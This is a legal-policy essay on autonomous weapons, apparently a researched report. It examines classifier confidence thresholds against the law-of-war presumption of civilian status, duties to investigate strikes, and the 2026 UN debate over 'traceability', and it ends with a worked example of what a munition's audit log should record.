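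The reversal drew criticism from military lawyers. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls it a well-intended mistake that could endanger both groups. Another post in the Articles of War series argues that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that lawyers must now advise commanders about a presumption without being able to say how much certainty overcomes it. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Britain's "substantial doubt" and to the Protocol. None of these texts settles whether a score of 0.80 for "tank" would be enough to permit an attack.

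### Why no treaty gives a percentage

Schmitt and Schauss describe an Australian proposal, made during the drafting of the Protocol, to presume that a person was a civilian until someone had established otherwise. Belgium and Britain proposed keeping the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference adopted neither proposal. Some delegates wanted a rule that soldiers would find easier to understand, but the final text doesn't define doubt.

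A rule against attacking with any doubt would contradict how states have long fought. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, an attacker should be as certain as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, including the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. Even the strictest US policies define the required certainty in words rather than numbers. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, a stricter standard than the law of war requires.

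The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper dated December 2025, objects to numbers on principle. It argues that whether a person is protected depends on status, conduct and intent, which nobody can reduce to numerical values in a target profile.

A percentage threshold set by law would also be hard to apply. The same score can correspond to very different chances of being right, depending on calibration and the base rate, so a rule requiring "95%" would have to specify how to measure that probability and for which place. And a commander may have a classifier's score, an informant's report and an intercepted call, of which only the score is a number.

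### A reasonable belief, a sliding scale or a fixed minimum?

One common standard is what a reasonable attacker would have done. An expert manual on air and missile warfare, quoted by Schmitt and Schauss, defines the relevant doubt as the amount that would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back from attacking. This standard suits a tribunal reviewing one decision, since the tribunal can consider everything the commander knew, but it gives little help to an officer who has to enter a threshold before a mission.

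Schmitt and Schauss propose a sliding scale, in which a more valuable target justifies accepting more doubt. They express it as

$$V_{DE} \cdot P_{DE} > V_{UH} \cdot P_{UH}$$

where $V_{DE}$ is the value of the desired effect, $P_{DE}$ the probability of achieving it, $V_{UH}$ the weight given to unintended harm from a misidentified target, and $P_{UH}$ the probability of that harm. Both probabilities depend on whether the identification is right. Let $p$ be the probability that it is. If the strike is equally likely to destroy either kind of object, and destroying the real target always brings the desired effect, the condition becomes

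$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{V_{UH}}{V_{DE}}$$

Schmitt and Schauss stress that the formula is a way of thinking about targeting and should not be applied mechanically. Still, it shows a problem with a pure sliding scale. Suppose destroying a missile launcher is worth twice as much as the harm of destroying a civilian truck. The attack would then pass the test whenever $p$ is above one third, even though the vehicle might be nearly twice as likely to be the truck. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation is never enough, but a one-in-three chance based on good evidence is not speculation. A presumption of civilian status would seem to mean little if that chance were enough to overcome it.

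The law professor Geoffrey Corn varies the standard by type of target, using levels of proof from US law on police searches. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his proposal, military personnel and equipment would require reasonable suspicion, normally civilian objects would require probable cause, and civilians taking part in fighting would require a preponderance of evidence. This is hard to apply to a classifier's output, because the standard depends on the type of target, which is itself uncertain.

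Adil Haque, another law professor, adds a fixed minimum. As Schmitt and Schauss describe it, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises with the risk to civilians and falls with the danger of sparing a real enemy. Haque also holds that killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing someone who may go on to kill an innocent person.

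Haque's condition about reliability is useful for confidence scores. A score of 0.95 appears to give odds of 19 to 1, but if nobody has tested the classifier in woodland, the score may be too unreliable there to support any belief. Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law, and they say their own approach is closer to what states have said. They have a point about how states describe their practice, but the text of the Protocol favours some minimum level of certainty, since an attacker should need more than a valuable target to overcome a presumption.

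### What a threshold decides

Suppose an armed force decides that striking a civilian vehicle is 19 times as bad as letting a military one escape. If the probability that a vehicle is military is $p$, attacking has an expected cost of $19(1-p)$ and holding fire has an expected cost of $p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.95$, so the weapon should attack only above that figure. Other ratios give other thresholds:

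| A wrong strike counts as | Break-even probability | Expected errors in 200 engagements at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missed target | 0.50 | 100 |
| 4 missed targets | 0.80 | 40 |
| 19 missed targets | 0.95 | 10 |
| 99 missed targets | 0.99 | 2 |
| 999 missed targets | 0.999 | 0.2 |

If the weapon attacked 200 vehicles, each with a perfectly calibrated score at the 0.95 threshold, it would hit 190 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones on average, even if the software had no faults. If the errors are independent, the chance of making none is about 1 in 28,500. The weapon would make fewer mistakes if some of the scores were well above the threshold.

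A developer who supplies a weapon with a default threshold of 0.95 has in effect chosen the ratio of 19 to 1, perhaps without realising it. Engineers can calculate the consequences of each threshold, but engineering can't settle how to weigh a civilian's life against a missed tank. Article 57 places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and Schmitt and Schauss leave the judgment to a reasonable commander. A government can set a stricter minimum for all its forces, as the United States did with "near certainty", but it can't authorise its commanders to go below what the law requires.

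A ratio fixed at launch can also become outdated. Schmitt and Schauss note that attacking troops who are retreating in disarray is usually worth less than attacking troops who are fighting. If an enemy unit starts to retreat this way while a munition is circling, the ratio should change, but the munition will keep using the old threshold unless someone can update it.

### A high score does not end the duty to check

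An attacker can often look again before deciding, but the break-even calculation compares only attacking now with losing the target. Schmitt and Schauss argue that even when attackers are certain enough to treat a target as a military objective, they must use feasible means to resolve any remaining doubt that goes beyond speculation. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, likewise insists that attackers exhaust their precautions before and while weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

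Suppose a second sensor confirms 90% of military vehicles and wrongly confirms 10% of civilian ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the classifier's. Of the 200 vehicles scored at 0.95, it would confirm 171 military vehicles and 1 civilian one. Attacking only the confirmed vehicles would reduce the expected number of civilian vehicles attacked from 10 to 1, but 19 military vehicles would need another look. If the sensor is available and there is time to use it, a commander could hardly justify skipping it by citing the score.

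An attacker cannot avoid this duty by choosing a weapon that is too fast to supervise. The ICRC argues that if the attacker could feasibly use a weapon that lets a person intervene and reduce civilian harm, the rules may require it. It also argues that a built-in safety feature such as automatic deactivation isn't enough by itself. The same reasoning applies to abstention, since an attacker whose munition withholds fire below a confidence score of 0.95 may still have failed to take other feasible precautions.

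### One attack or two hundred?

The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so even a careful commander can make mistakes, and ten mistaken strikes are not necessarily ten violations. But the officer who chose the threshold knew before the first launch that the system would hit about ten civilian vehicles.

According to the ICRC, an autonomous weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a target, and each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. So the user must ensure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what counts as one attack. Several states, including Britain, Germany and the United States, want to judge the military advantage from an attack "as a whole", not only from its parts. That could matter for proportionality, for instance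 when several munitions are destroying parts of one air defence system, but it doesn't make a civilian truck a lawful target.

The ICRC goes further on mistaken targets. It would consider an attack indiscriminate if the user sent an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle and could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. Ten expected strikes on civilian vehicles would clearly qualify, but 0.2 might not, and the ICRC's paper gives no threshold. Among other restrictions, the paper recommends limiting the number of strikes, which reduces the expected number of errors. With a limit of five strikes, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct, that number falls to 0.25, although there is still a 23% chance of at least one error.

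A decision-support system could lead to the same ten deaths without anyone deciding to accept ten. An officer might approve 200 strikes one at a time, each with a 5% risk of killing a civilian that seemed reasonable. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. The ICRC, in its commentary on the Protocol, interprets this duty as covering more than individual attacks, as do Schmitt and Schauss, though others disagree. On the broader reading, whoever sets the threshold for a whole campaign has a legal duty to consider the total expected civilian deaths.

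### From "truck, 0.99" to a lawful target

All these calculations treat the score as the probability that a target is lawful, but in practice it is at best the probability that an object belongs to a category. Under the law, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

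A tank usually meets the definition of a military objective by its nature. A truck meets it only if the enemy is using it or intends to use it for military purposes, or if its location contributes to military action. If one truck in fifty on a road is carrying soldiers, a vehicle labelled "truck, 0.99" has about a 2% chance of being one of them, assuming the label gives no other clue. The ICRC notes that a requisitioned vehicle contributes to military action only while the army is using it, so a finding that was correct in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

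The difficulty is greater for people. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous: Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A wounded soldier might crawl towards enemy lines to get medical help. A classifier could correctly label all of these people "soldier" and still lead to an unlawful attack.

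Proportionality depends on who is nearby and what the strike would achieve. A weapon could have a separate detector for bystanders, but the detector's score could also be wrong, and it would not determine how much civilian harm is excessive.

The ICRC therefore recommends that a new treaty prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict all others to objects that are military by nature. Its analysis excludes decision-support systems. The ICRC (2026) repeated both recommendations in August. Under such limits, knowing a target's category would settle more of the legal question, though not all of it.

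### When software changes after its review

Legal reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, so test results are useful to them only if the tests resemble that use. For a classifier, they would need error rates at the intended threshold, broken down by type of vehicle and surroundings, because a classifier with a good average score could still fail completely in towns.

The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again after a modification that changes its function or effects. Retraining a classifier can do this, and so can adjusting the temperature that rescales its scores, because the system may then attack where it would previously have abstained. On the ICRC's reasoning, such an adjustment calls for a new review.

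### Does the law require an explanation?

None of these articles mentions explanations, so the question is whether attackers can comply without them.

The ICRC bases its argument on the ban on indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. It argues that people who can't understand, predict or explain a system's output can neither direct the weapon nor limit its effects. It compares the problem to guided munitions, whose users need to know whether a weapon follows a laser or GPS to judge whether smoke will disrupt its guidance. Similarly, a commander needs to know if a classifier relies on grass, because otherwise good test results from a meadow could seem to justify using it in a town. Hughes adds that opaque algorithms make it harder for operators, commanders and weapons reviewers to fulfil their legal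 duties.

The opposing case starts from the same ban, which concerns where a weapon can be directed and what its effects are. Users can learn both from how the weapon performs. If a camera-guided weapon has made no mistakes in hundreds of recent encounters on one road, its users can foresee what it will do there without knowing how it recognises a tank. They also rely on human spotters without knowing how the spotters recognise one. Blanchard and Bruun likewise describe the legal concern as whether users can reasonably foresee and control the effects. Salmanowitz favours explanations as an aid to judging whether a weapon is lawful, but does not claim that the law requires them.

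The two positions are closer than they look. The ICRC asks users to understand the sensors, the target profile, the likely effects, the risk of error and the enemy's countermeasures. A good test report and a clear description of the system could provide most of that, and a heat map for each target would add little. Existing law most plausibly requires that a weapon's effects be foreseeable and that users understand the system well enough to foresee them.

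Users of a fixed camera on a familiar road may need to know very little about how its classifier works. For a munition searching an unfamiliar town, they would need to know which cues the classifier relies on and whether those cues still work there. Adding an explanation method might not provide this knowledge, because such methods often miss cues that nobody suspects. If users cannot get it another way, the lawful choice is not to use the weapon in that town.

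## Which rules require records of an attack?

Suppose a commander sends a munition into the unfamiliar town anyway, and it destroys a civilian bus. Investigators would want the image from the munition's camera, the classifier's scores and the confidence threshold in use that day. Several rules oblige a state to investigate such a strike, but no treaty in force expressly obliges it to keep those records.

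States have accepted narrower record-keeping duties under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its amended protocol on mines requires parties to record where they lay mines. Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, requires parties to record their use of explosive munitions as far as practicable, and its annex lists the type, approximate number and targeted area as details to record. These records help clearance teams find unexploded weapons. An entry for the bus strike could show that one munition exploded on the market road, but not why the weapon hit a bus.

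### Duties to punish and report violations

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind every state. They require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. Under Additional Protocol I, grave breaches also include wilful attacks that kill or seriously injure civilians. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act as well. Article 87 requires states to make their commanders prevent and stop violations and report them to the competent authorities.

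Hitting a bus by mistake is not a grave breach, because a grave breach requires intent. To tell a mistake from a crime, investigators need evidence of what the officer knew. They can't tell from the wreck whether the officer had good reason to think the road was closed to civilian traffic, or knew that buses used it and lowered the confidence threshold anyway.

Under Article 86, superiors are also responsible for a subordinate's violation if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible steps to prevent or punish it. For an autonomous munition, this rule makes a commander responsible only for violations by the people who set it up and launched it, because the munition itself is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Logs could give a commander information about such violations. If logs from earlier strikes show officers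 repeatedly launching the munition at roads full of buses, a commander who has those logs can't easily claim ignorance.

The rule therefore gives commanders a bad incentive to collect fewer records, because the information they hold could count against them. In the Čelebići case in 2001, appeals judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior is not criminally liable merely for neglecting to acquire information. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter and also covers military commanders who "should have known" of their forces' crimes. But even that rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and it does not require anyone to fit a weapon with a recorder.

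### Investigations under the right to life

Human rights treaties provide a second basis for investigating deaths. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly affirmed in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* that both human rights law and the law of war apply to autonomous weapons. States disagree about how far human rights law applies to fighting outside their own territory.

The leading European case is *Hanan v. Germany*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2021. In September 2009, a German colonel near Kunduz in Afghanistan ordered US aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that Taliban fighters had seized. The bombs also killed civilians, including two sons of Abdul Hanan, who brought the case. The Court held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths, even though the strike took place abroad during an armed conflict. It also held that Germany had met this duty.

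German prosecutors had closed their investigation because they concluded that the colonel believed only insurgents were near the tankers. Besides his own account, they had recordings of the radio traffic with the pilots and infrared video from the aircraft.

The Court reached the opposite result in *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), which concerned a fatal shooting at a checkpoint in Iraq. Among other failings, the Dutch military had failed to give the judicial authorities some of the witness statements and a list of the Iraqi guards who had fired. Metal fragments from the victim's body had also gone missing.

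These cases show that losing or withholding evidence can violate the right to life, but neither required a state to create a particular kind of record before an attack. The Court also requires states to involve the victims' relatives as far as necessary to protect their interests. This can include access to the file, though not necessarily to every classified document.

The most direct guidance on records is not binding. In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research institute, published guidelines on investigating violations of the law of war. The guidelines recommend that armed forces record their operations and secure evidence at the scene where feasible. They cover criminal investigations and administrative ones, which can look for faulty procedures even if nobody is suspected of a crime. An administrative investigation would suit the bus strike if the cause turned out to be a badly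 tested classifier.

### Does a duty to investigate imply a duty to log?

The main argument that the duty to investigate requires records is that the evidence may otherwise be lost. Investigators can ask a soldier what happened after a shooting, but there may be no one who saw the image that led an autonomous weapon to attack, and the explosion may have destroyed the only copy. A state that uses such a weapon without keeping any records has therefore made a full investigation impossible in advance.

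However, the law requires only that armies take reasonable steps to investigate, not that they succeed. Armies don't have to mount a camera on every rifle, although this would make many shootings easier to investigate. Without a log, investigators could still examine the wreckage, question the people who planned the attack and test the classifier on pictures of similar buses. Recording could also help the enemy. A munition that transmits its data may reveal its position, and an enemy who captures a recorder may learn how to deceive the weapon.

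The duty is clearest for records that already exist. If the munition had transmitted its scores and the armed force deleted them after learning about the bus, the state would have failed to secure evidence. A duty to create records is harder to derive and depends on what is practicable. If the software already computes the scores and the munition has a working link, saving them takes little effort, and a state would struggle to explain why it didn't. If the munition flies without a link and explodes on impact, saving the camera image may be impossible. The force could still record who approved the launch and with what settings, because that information is available on the ground before launch.

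On the most plausible reading, a duty to conduct effective investigations requires records of the human decisions in almost every case, and of the weapon's own processing where practicable. This is an inference from general rules, and a state could contest it. No international court is known to have applied these duties to an autonomous weapon.

### What "traceable" means in national and NATO rules

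Armed forces have written more specific rules for themselves, several of which use the word "traceable" or a similar term. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems, requires AI in those systems to comply with the department's ethical principles. One principle is that AI must be "traceable", meaning that relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation must be open to audit.

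This mainly concerns how developers built the system. An auditor might learn that the training images included 4,000 tanks and only 30 buses, which could help explain the strike. But neither the principle nor the directive specifies a log of each attack, so the auditor might not learn what score the classifier gave this bus. The directive is also an internal policy, which the department can change without a vote in Congress.

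A separate US policy, the department's 2020 directive on its law of war programme, requires units to report incidents involving any weapon when credible information suggests a possible violation. Such a report could lead to an investigation of the bus strike, but the directive does not specify what data the munition had to keep.

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, published in November 2024. It covers the whole life of a system and requires project teams to document their assessments of its ethical risks. The directive puts into practice Britain's ethical principles for military AI, which require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs. As in the American rules, most of the required documents concern decisions about the system, not what it did in a particular attack.

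NATO adopted its principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. One principle, "explainability and traceability", requires applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, with checks at NATO or national level. The principles are political commitments, and each ally decides what to record, how long to keep it and whether to share it after a joint operation. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown had difficulty getting American technical data in a compatible format, and a principle this general wouldn't prevent the same problem from recurring.

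### The EU's logging duty excludes weapons

The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and users must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months, and a competent authority can obtain the provider's logs with a reasoned request.

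For systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition cameras, the Act requires logs to record at least when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. These requirements take effect only once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply.

But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that states or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, if police use a high-risk system to compare faces at a railway station with a list of suspects, it must log each match and who checked it. If an army uses the same software only to select people to attack, the Act requires no log, although a mistake could kill someone. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so software with both civilian and military uses can still fall under the Act for its civilian use.

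The exclusion reflects the division of powers in the EU, where national security remains the responsibility of each member state. It does not mean that logging is technically impossible in weapons. But the civilian rule couldn't simply be copied, because a loitering munition may have no data link and may fly only once, while a fixed station camera can upload its records every night.

### Traceability enters the UN draft

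A treaty on autonomous weapons could close this gap. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be legally binding. The group decided by consensus, so any state party to the convention could block a text.

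The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained two provisions that could have led to better records. It said that states "should" provide understandable human-machine interfaces and "must" ensure effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and responding to incidents that might involve violations. It also called for testing and training so that people would understand what a system could and could not do.

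The draft did not mention traceability, logs or the preservation of data. An interface can be understandable during an attack without keeping a record of what it displayed. A state could also have set up an investigation office, as the draft required, without keeping any records for it to examine.

In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the provisions on testing, training and other measures over a weapon's lifetime to become binding. In its statement, *Box IV* (2026), it asked the group to delete wording that separated these measures from states' legal obligations.

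The draft the chair circulated in July went further than the December version. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the operation and functioning of autonomous weapons. The ICRC argued that this paragraph, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. That argument is stronger for predictability than for traceability, because a commander needs to predict a weapon's effects before launching it, while a record of the attack helps mostly afterwards, by showing whether the prediction was right.

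### The dispute over the word

States debated these terms in the group's last week of meetings, from 31 August to 4 September. The main public account is a set of transcripts, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, which are not official records, so they are a better guide to each state's position than to its exact words.

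Britain said that "traceable" has no distinct legal meaning and could mislead. In technical use, it said, the term usually means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin and history of its data, and the decision logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to the person accountable for it. Because this is so close to explainability, Britain suggested using only that term, although it did not object to keeping both together.

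The two ideas overlap less than Britain implied. An explanation shown on a screen may leave no record, and investigators who have the original image and software version can rerun even a network that nobody can explain.

Other states worried about the standard the terms would set. Australia accepted that the terms mattered to many delegations but wanted them qualified by a word such as "adequately". Singapore supported a similar qualifier. Mexico welcomed the terms as a basis for human control and accountability.

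On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft and told delegations he had amended paragraph 39 to clarify what the disputed concepts meant in this context, according to United Nations transcripts of the morning session. The revision kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable", almost the reverse of what Britain had proposed. Chile, Peru, Pakistan and Austria regretted the removal of that word.

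In the afternoon session, according to the United Nations transcript, the United States said it would prefer to delete paragraph 39(c) but was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the term set or how it related to the law of war. Türkiye asked for a qualifier on predictability, arguing that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a learning system or any other complex system.

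Pakistan replied that it could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability. It was open to qualifiers but wanted to keep the concept. Ireland, Panama, Switzerland and Belgium also opposed removing the paragraph's main ideas. Israel's objection to the vague wording was reasonable, but a definition would have addressed it better than deletion.

A speaker from Nottingham University offered one. In that proposal, traceability means recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Of all the definitions discussed, this comes closest to a duty to keep an audit log. The differences matter in the case of the bus:

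- The American ethical principle would give auditors the design documents and data sources, but perhaps nothing from the day of the attack.
- Britain's reading would require someone to be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind the label "truck". The definition doesn't mention storing the data this would take.
- The Nottingham definition would expressly require the force to record and keep the inputs and outputs. It sets no retention period and gives no outsider a right to see them.

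### Must states be able to investigate?

The paragraph on internal investigations, by then number 46, also became weaker. The chair said he had reduced it to its essentials so that it would not interfere in states' internal affairs. Britain noted that the paragraph no longer mentioned investigating, reporting and taking appropriate action, which left the purpose of the mechanisms unclear, and suggested adding that they should "address" incidents.

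States also disagreed about the verb. The United States did not consider the paragraph a statement of existing law and wanted to replace "must" with "need to". Britain and South Korea agreed. Russia wanted the paragraph to say only that states "are encouraged to" have such mechanisms, while Panama wanted to keep "must" for the sake of accountability. Earlier in the week, Ukraine had argued that the duties to suppress violations and to have effective ways of investigating them already reflected customary law.

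The American objection concerns a general duty to maintain a working system for investigating incidents. The United States does not deny that states must prosecute grave breaches, as the Geneva Conventions plainly require. But the investigative system would collect the records, often before anyone knows whether a crime has taken place. If states have no legal duty to maintain that system, the argument for an implied duty to keep logs is weaker.

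### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the elements created no new legal obligations and that nothing in the report required states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Under this reading, a state could still keep full logs for its own investigators, but it would be harder for outsiders to rerun the classifier and check the official account.

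Türkiye's statement also shows that the text had changed again since the previous day. The paragraph on legal reviews had moved from 38 to 37, and 46, previously the number of the paragraph on internal investigations, was now the number of a paragraph in the group's recommendations. Some text had evidently been removed, but it can't be identified from the numbering.

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the announcement that 128 countries had agreed on the text, which was not yet public. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, has since listed the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Public statements about the report do not reproduce the paragraph on traceability, so the adopted wording is unconfirmed here, and the term "traceability" may have been dropped.

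The fullest available description is the chair's presentation to the next meeting, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the elements included measures to reduce risks over a weapon's lifetime, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He also mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability, but not traceability, explainability or logs. The omission proves little, because he was summarising a long report. However, Austria complained at the same meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs and made fundamental changes at the last minute.

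### Two more years of talks

The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Many states wanted the conference to start treaty negotiations. By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a new binding protocol within a year.

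The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and pointed out that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

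Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". It cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS as reporting that most countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Because the CCW works by consensus, either country can block a binding protocol there.

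States may agree to a duty to keep records more easily than to a ban, because it would still let them use any weapon they consider lawful and because Protocol V offers a precedent. But the September debate suggests that the word "traceable" alone would achieve little. An effective rule would have to specify which data states must record, how long they must keep it and who can demand to see it.

### The rules compared

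The table covers records of attacks and of the systems that carry them out. "Not specified" means that any duty to keep a record has to follow from a more general duty.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What must be recorded | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, Articles 86 and 87 | States party to each treaty | Not specified; commanders must report violations | The competent authorities |
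| CCW Protocol V | States party to the protocol | Use of explosive munitions, as far as practicable | Those who control or clear the area |
| Right to life, European Convention on Human Rights | Its member states, where they have jurisdiction | Not specified; states must take reasonable steps to secure evidence | Investigators and courts; relatives as far as their interests require |
| ICRC and Geneva Academy guidelines (2019) | Nobody | Military operations and evidence from the scene, where feasible | Mainly investigators |
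| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) and the "traceable" principle | US Department of Defense | Data sources, methods and design documentation; no log of each attack specified | Relevant personnel and auditors |
| British JSP 936 (2024) | Ministry of Defence | Risk assessments and other project documents | Mainly officials within the ministry |
| NATO principles (2021) | Allies, as a political commitment | Not specified | NATO or national reviewers |
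| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems, but not for exclusively military use | Automatic logs of events | Providers, users and, on request, authorities |
| UN elements (September 2026) | Nobody yet | Unconfirmed; the draft of 3 September required systems to be "traceable" | Unconfirmed; Türkiye rejects any duty to share code or training data |

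## What must a log contain for a strike to be reviewed?

None of these rules lists the data that a weapon should record about an attack, and civilian law offers little to copy. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the EU's AI Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote identification; for other uses, the Act and the official request for technical standards each refer to the other. A European standard on logging was still a draft in August.

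According to the transcript of the UN talks, Utrecht University proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that are sufficient for them to recount and review how a weapon functioned.

### Questions and fields

Just Security's *Investigating Misconduct in War Is Already Difficult* points out that investigators must establish what users knew or had reason to know about likely harm, and who was supposed to do what, and when. Working back from such questions gives a list of fields:

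| Question | Data to record | What would be unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the weapon sense? | Images and other raw sensor data, with the weapon's position and viewing angle | Whether anyone could have recognised the vehicle |
| What did the software conclude, and how surely? | The scores for all categories in each frame, and how the software combined them | Whether "truck" came a close second |
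| Which software was running? | The exact version of the model and its settings, with the time of any change | Whether the test results apply to it |
| Which limits applied, and who set them? | Threshold, target list, area, time limit and number of strikes, with the name and time for each entry | Whether somebody had lowered the threshold |
| What did people see? | A copy of the screen | Whether a warning reached anyone |
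| What did people do? | Commands and the identities of those who gave them | Who approved or tried to stop the attack |
| Could they have stopped it? | Link status, delay, and the last moment at which an abort would work | Whether the operator was slow or powerless |
| In what order did it happen? | One synchronised clock for all devices | Whether a command came before or after an event |

The software version needs its own time stamp because it can change during a flight. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes a three-hour test in April in which control of a Northrop Grumman test aircraft passed between three companies' autonomy software. If such an aircraft fired a missile and the log recorded only the software loaded at take-off, investigators might trace the launch to the wrong company.

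To record who approved the limits, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever approves a mission plan sign it cryptographically and register it together with the state of the model. Davit Khachatryan suggests that the operational logs include a table of who is responsible for what. Either would make it harder for an officer to claim later that someone else set the threshold.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes filming the console and the operator's hands as well as storing what the operator saw. With a decision-support system, the record of what the human saw and did is the most important part of the log. It should show which images the analyst opened, for how long, and what the analyst then approved.

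### An invented engagement

Suppose a loitering munition searches a road for tanks. It attacks without approval once the score for "tank" reaches its threshold, but an operator watching over a video link can abort. One officer set the threshold to 0.95 at 11:20, and another lowered it to 0.90 at 13:40. The munition took off at 14:00. Part of its log looks like this:

| Time | Munition | Operator's screen | Operator |
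|---|---|---|---|
| 14:17:02.0 | Tank 0.71, truck 0.24, bus 0.05; keeps tracking | Box around vehicle, "tank 0.71" | – |
| 14:17:05.0 | Tank 0.93, truck 0.05, bus 0.02; all conditions met, starts to dive | "Tank 0.93" | – |
| 14:17:06.0 | Diving | "Engaging" alert and abort button appear | – |
| 14:17:08.0 | Tank 0.74, truck 0.22, bus 0.04 | Still "tank 0.93" | Moves cursor towards button |
| 14:17:10.0 | Stops accepting abort commands | Button still visible | – |
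| 14:17:10.3 | Diving | Button still visible | Presses abort |
| 14:17:12.0 | Impact, data end | Video lost | – |

Investigators could establish that the confidence score dropped below the threshold two seconds before the last chance to abort, but the munition continued its dive. The operator could not have known about the drop because the screen still showed the old score. Without the logged copy of the screen, it would look as if the operator had ignored a warning.

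The lower score doesn't prove that the vehicle was a truck, because a camera looks down more steeply as the munition dives, and classifiers can do badly at unfamiliar angles. Investigators would have to study the images or the wreck to find out what the vehicle was.

They could also establish that the operator had four seconds, from the alert at 14:17:06 to the cut-off at 14:17:10. The dive lasted seven seconds, so anyone with a log of only the munition would overestimate how long the operator had. From the record of settings, they could tell that the munition would not have started its dive at that moment if the threshold had still been 0.95.

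These findings depend on whether the console's and the munition's clocks agreed. If the console's clock ran half a second ahead, the operator pressed the button at 14:17:09.8 by the munition's clock. If the delay on the link was also negligible, the command arrived in time and the munition failed to execute it.

The log cannot show a surrender that the camera did not capture, such as a crew member standing behind the vehicle with raised hands. Investigators would need witnesses or images from another angle.

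A log cannot record what the operator was thinking. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) gives an example of a drone log that includes the pilot's intentions, but notes that no technical system could have recorded them. Someone would have to ask the pilot, who might lie, or infer the intentions from other witnesses' accounts.

### Storage and loss

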